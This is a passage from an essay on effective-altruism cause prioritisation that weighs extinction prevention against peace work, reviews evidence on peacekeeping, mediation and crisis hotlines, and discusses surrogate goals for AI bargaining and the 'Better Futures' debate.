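Preventing extinction may not be the best way to promote peace, even if many ways of doing it make the world a little more peaceful. DiGiovanni raises this objection in his reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He finds it plausible that reducing extinction risk generally requires more coordination, and he agrees that coordination is good. This is a reason to prefer extinction prevention to doing nothing, but donors have other options. DiGiovanni notes that the most plausible ways of reducing s-risks also involve promoting cooperation, so this benefit may not favour extinction prevention over those options.

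He adds that if better coordination is what lowers the risk of extinction, people who mainly want coordination should promote it directly. He makes an exception for people who care more about the other benefits of extinction prevention.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that broad efforts do more for peace than targeted ones, but point out that targeted efforts are more neglected. An extra person or dollar may therefore achieve more in biosecurity, for example, than in diplomacy.

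Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival, and a donor can fund either a vaccine programme or diplomacy. The vaccine programme would raise the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points without changing how valuable the future would be if humanity survived. Diplomacy would raise the chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points, but would also raise the value of that future by 0.1. The table shows the total benefit of each.

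| Value of survival (V) | Vaccine programme | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| −50 | −0.10 | 0.065 |

The vaccine programme is better only if V, the value of the surviving future, is above 60. Diplomacy does some good in every row, so people who disagree about whether humanity's survival is good could all support it. But if diplomacy achieved only a tenth as much as the example assumes, the vaccine programme would be better whenever V was above about 5. The case for direct work therefore depends on how much peace reduces other risks and on whether anyone knows how to bring it about.

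### Tension as a cause of other risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor that makes several catastrophes more likely. Health researchers similarly count the deaths from smoking, which contributes to many diseases, as well as the deaths from each disease. Ord measures war's contribution by comparing the existential risk we face now with the risk we would face if we knew that no such war would happen.

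Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear without great-power war. He puts nuclear war at only 0.1 points, engineered pandemics at about 3.3 and AI at 10. The figure for great-power war overlaps with the others, because much of it comes from war making those risks worse. On his estimates, a 10 per cent cut in the risk from war would do more good than the same cut in the risk from nuclear weapons alone, but much less than the same cut in the risk from AI.

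Tension can also do harm without a war, because rivals stop cooperating on other problems. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan, and after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

Before the 80,000 Hours profile, its author built a rough model of how great-power war could lead to an existential catastrophe before 2100. In the main route, somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction, somebody uses it, perhaps by accident, and this causes an existential catastrophe. The author thought the invention more likely than not. The estimated chance that somebody would then use the weapon was 30–70 per cent if a great-power war occurred and 5–30 per cent if not. If the weapon was used, the estimated chance of an existential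 catastrophe was 0.5–25 per cent with a war and 0.1–15 per cent without one.

Taking figures from within those ranges, suppose the chance of invention is 70 per cent. If war raises the chance of use from 20 to 60 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe after use from 4 to 10 per cent, the total risk is 4.2 per cent with a war and 0.56 per cent without. The author put the chance of a serious war at about 35 per cent, which makes the average risk 1.8 per cent. Halving the chance of war would lower this to 1.2 per cent, even if nobody did anything about the weapons themselves.

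More than 99 per cent of the risk in the model comes from new weapons. Even if there is a war, the chance that a victor would permanently impose its values on the world is only 1 in 10,000, which the author calculated by multiplying a 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian power would take over the world by a 1 per cent chance that nobody could ever undo it. The model therefore supports peace work mostly as a way to prevent extinction or collapse, and hardly at all as a way to avoid the futures that Brauner and Grosse-Holz feared most. But it defines lock-in very strictly, as a world with no variation in values and no hope of any later, so a tyranny that lasted ten thousand years and then fell would not count.

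The model leaves out the effects of tension without war because the author was too unsure of them. Hostile states might invest more in defences that also protect against accidents. A divided world might also be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere, for instance in responding to a pandemic.

Disarming unilaterally can also help the more dangerous side win, as dropping out of an AI race can. Britain and the United States might have lowered tension in the 1930s by spending less on arms, but that would have given Hitler a better chance of victory. Because the model uses a 1 in 10,000 chance of lock-in, this danger barely affects its results. Someone who thinks lock-in is much more likely should care a great deal about which side a peace proposal favours.

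### Does peace work succeed?

UN peacekeeping in civil wars has the best evidence. In a 2008 book, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires with and without peacekeepers. Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, so a simple comparison would understate their effect. After allowing for this, she found that their presence reduced the risk of renewed war by more than half.

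Peacekeepers can also save lives while a war continues. In a 2013 paper, Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon analyzed monthly data on African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their statistical model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in a typical conflict without UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000.

Peacekeepers don't go to wars at random, so hidden differences between the wars might explain such results. A 2020 study by Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek partly avoided this problem. African countries take turns on the UN Security Council, and a country with a seat has more power to send peacekeepers to the conflicts it cares about. The timing of its turn has little to do with how deadly those conflicts are about to become, so the extra peacekeepers arrive partly by chance. The study found that they protected civilians.

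These effects are large enough to change the total amount of war in the world. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård estimated in 2019 that if the UN had spent $200 billion on peacekeeping with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013, there would have been up to two-thirds less major conflict than with no peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer people would have died. That comes to about $1.3 million per life saved, before counting the other benefits of peace.

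The evidence on mediation is more mixed. Kyle Beardsley studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediators help the parties reach agreements and reduce tension in the short run. But mediated settlements can be less stable over time, particularly if the mediator used threats or rewards to obtain them. For example, if a rich country pays two rivals to sign a treaty that neither would have accepted otherwise, they have less reason to keep to it when the payments stop or the balance of power changes.

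The strongest experiment on settling disputes was much smaller in scale. Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair studied a campaign in Liberia that taught people how to negotiate and mediate. Of 246 towns, 86 were randomly chosen for the training, which reached about 15 per cent of their adults. A year later, those towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others, and people who had not attended benefited too. But the trained towns also had more unofficial punishment of suspected wrongdoers. Stronger local cooperation can make a community harsher towards people it thinks have broken its rules.

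The only evidence on communication during crises comes from individual cases. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole because its pilot had made a navigation error. 80,000 Hours recounts that Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time. Nikita Khrushchev wrote angrily to John F. Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. A quick explanation would have been valuable, but messages between the two leaders could take many hours.

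The hotline that followed has sometimes served this purpose. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

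Researchers probably can't measure the effect of hotlines statistically. If a hotline halved the chance that a crisis leads to war, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, we would expect one war in 100 crises with a hotline and two in 100 without, a difference that could easily be luck. The case for hotlines is instead that they cost little and rarely do harm.

Most of the stronger evidence does not apply well to great powers. After a civil war, each side is afraid to disarm first, and peacekeepers help by watching both sides and protecting whichever is weaker. No outside army could protect the United States and China from each other. The permanent members of the Security Council can also veto any mission that would constrain them.

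Measures that depend on information rather than force are more promising. In a separate study of ceasefires between states, Fortna found that demilitarised zones and joint commissions for settling disputes made peace last longer. A mediator can also help leaders step back without pressuring them. During the missile crisis, the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, proposed that Soviet ships stay away from the American blockade for a few days and that American ships avoid confronting them. Both leaders accepted, but they may already have wanted to avoid a clash, so it is hard to know how much U Thant contributed.

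In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik collects other cases in which individuals may have influenced relations between great powers. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested nuclear safeguards that might not have occurred to anyone else. Anti-nuclear protest, including a huge demonstration in the United States in June 1982, may have helped turn Ronald Reagan from a hawk into an advocate of disarmament. Tomasik guesses there is more than a one-in-three chance that human choices can affect whether rivals compromise over AI. However, looking for successes among famous cases is a poor way to learn how often such efforts fail.

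He thinks it is more useful to directly promote compromise over AI, and the political and cultural institutions that support it, than to prevent catastrophes in order to make compromise more likely. This agrees with DiGiovanni's argument, but neither had evidence that such work succeeds between great powers.

### A crowded and difficult field

Far more people try to prevent war than try to prevent most of the other disasters that worry Ord. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that 250,000 US government employees work on issues related to great-power war, and supposes that 5 per cent of their effort goes to the most important issues, which is equivalent to 12,500 people. Another 500 in think tanks and universities bring the total to 13,000. Counting the rest of the world might double or triple that. By an earlier estimate, only about 400 people worked on existential risks from AI, though that field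 has since grown.

Even a crowded field can lack people with the right skills. Early in the Cold War, American analysts wrongly believed that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger than their own and that its lead was growing, and their mistake helped drive the arms race. A few better analysts in the right positions might have achieved more than thousands of other officials. 80,000 Hours thinks people who combine two kinds of expertise, such as China and AI, are especially scarce.

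But experts disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether trade makes states more peaceful, so someone who gains influence over foreign policy may not know what to recommend. 80,000 Hours suggests aiming to improve decisions case by case instead of campaigning for a particular policy.

The profile's best guess is that the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce by a given amount than a specific risk such as a biological catastrophe. Peace work partly makes up for this by reducing all five risks in the profile's estimate at once. But even if the five were equally large and war caused all of them, peace work would do only half as much good as work on one of them (5 ÷ 10). The profile concludes that most people should work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times as effective at preventing war.

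War causes only part of the risk from AI or biological weapons, so reducing war would do less than the example assumes. But peace work is worth more if peace also makes the surviving future better, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim. If broad work is worth half as much as targeted work before counting this extra benefit, the extra benefit would have to be at least as large as the benefit to survival for peace work to match targeted work. The factor of ten is a guess, which the profile's author says could easily be wrong.

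### Making conflict less terrible when it happens

Besides working on world peace or biosecurity, someone who wants above all to avoid the worst futures has a narrower option, which is to limit the harm if powerful agents fail to agree. DiGiovanni thinks targeted work of this kind is less likely to backfire than broad social change, because it alters fewer things. But it depends on a particular account of how the harm would happen, which could be wrong.

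One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner really cares about. Tobias Baumann's example is an AI that wants to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. In the earlier example, each failed threat did 50 worth of harm to the target. If the AI wants to prevent the sphere as much as it wants to prevent that harm, the threatener can threaten to make one instead. If making the sphere also costs 2 and half of all targets still refuse, the threatener still gains 4 on average. But a failed threat now produces only a platinum sphere, so the average harm from failed threats falls from 25 to zero.

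For this to work, the AI has to give in to the new threats exactly as often as it would have given in to the old ones. If it gave in less often, the threatener would go back to threatening people, and if it gave in more often, the owner would lose more money. The AI also must not waste resources guarding the world's platinum. A threatener who can reach the owner directly may ignore the AI, because the owner doesn't care about spheres.

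A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed in 2021. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions people give their representatives so that every side is at least as well off as it would have been under the original instructions, however the representatives would have behaved. This avoids a common difficulty in bargaining, because the sides don't need to agree on what deal would be fair or how likely a conflict is.

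Suppose that A and B let AI systems negotiate over the province worth 200, which A would win in a war with probability 0.6. If the systems fail to reach a deal, A and B will go to war, and each will lose 10 by fighting. A and B could tell their systems to negotiate exactly as before, but to replace any war with a lottery that gives A the province with probability 0.6. This changes nothing if the systems reach a deal, but if they don't, A expects 120 instead of 110, and B expects 80 instead of 70.

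The systems may not behave exactly as before. The harm a war would do gives each system a reason to moderate its demands. If a system knew that failed talks would lead only to a lottery, it might demand more, and the sides would then reach fewer deals. A and B also need some way to make the loser hand over the province, which brings back the commitment problem. These methods are most promising for AI systems that can inspect one another's instructions, and nobody has yet shown that the methods would work in a real conflict.

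Neither method would help the victims of a ruler who wants them to suffer, so DiGiovanni also discusses ways to keep malevolent people from power. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. Someone who enjoys cruelty may therefore also be unusually good at manipulating people and keen to gain power, which makes the problem worse than the rarity of such people would suggest.

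AI companies could protect their systems from theft and make sure that no executive can control a powerful model alone. DiGiovanni also thinks that more stable democracies may make it harder for malevolent people to take over. Screening candidates for dangerous traits would be more direct, but the people it is meant to catch are good at deceiving others. A government could also use a test for "malevolence" to exclude its opponents.

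Limits on what one person can do with an army of obedient machines would help in war or peace, so they cover some of the cases that peace work misses. If the worst future is a secure tyranny that never fights anyone, better relations between governments might do nothing to prevent it and could even make the tyrant safer.

### Should survival come first?

In his 2025 "Better Futures" essays, MacAskill argues that people who care about the long-term future should focus more on making it good and less on ensuring that humanity survives. Forethought's model supports this view if survival is likely and the expected future is mediocre.

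MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a very good future is a narrow target. People might be free, rich and happy, yet one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, could still lose most of the value the future could have had. If the future's value is the product of five factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they share out outer space, then getting each factor 60 per cent right achieves only about 8 per cent of the possible value (0.6⁵). This conclusion depends on multiplying the factors, because the same future would have 60 per cent of its possible value if they were added instead.

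MacAskill also argues that advanced AI may let decisions made this century last for a very long time, so improvements made now need not fade. His suggestions include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, agreeing on rules for space before anyone claims it, and deciding what rights digital minds should have. Most of these steps would also reduce the danger of a war between great powers over the same issues.

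People who put survival first mainly reply that nobody knows how to improve the distant future. In *Discussion Thread*, a collection of comments from a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, several participants agreed that better futures might matter more but thought they were much harder to bring about. One argued that extinction is among the very few events whose effects we can expect to last. If nine out of ten improvements to the future faded, the eightfold advantage in Forethought's example would disappear.

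Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly say work against extinction is urgent and has unusual leverage. They think it is easier to prevent a specific event this century than to reliably influence what happens millions of years later. But they grant that the size of the difference is unclear and that people may still find good ways to improve the future.

Another reply concerns moral uncertainty. One participant pointed out that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now, and preferred to make sure there is a future without trying to shape it. Someone else answered that this undermines the case for survival too, because if people's ideas of a good future are so unreliable, we should be less confident that the future they build will be good.

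DiGiovanni doubts the argument that preventing extinction deserves special priority because extinction is final, whereas later generations will know more and can correct our other mistakes. The futures with the most suffering tend to be those in which people who hold ordinary human values have already lost control, so nobody would be able to correct the mistakes. Settlers who spread through space before thinking carefully about their values would also be too far apart to coordinate afterwards.

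The participants also disagreed about which kind of work is more neglected. One noted that almost every political movement is trying to improve the future. Another replied that these movements mostly assume the world will go on working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are planning for a time when very capable AI is everywhere.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as extinction. The debate's organisers defined it as the end of all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a world in which AI had replaced humanity might count as survival. One participant argued that, on this definition, most of the risk of extinction comes from future war, because an AI that killed all humans would usually still exist. Preventing war would then be the main way to prevent extinction, and most work on AI safety would count as trying to improve the future in which intelligent life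 survives.
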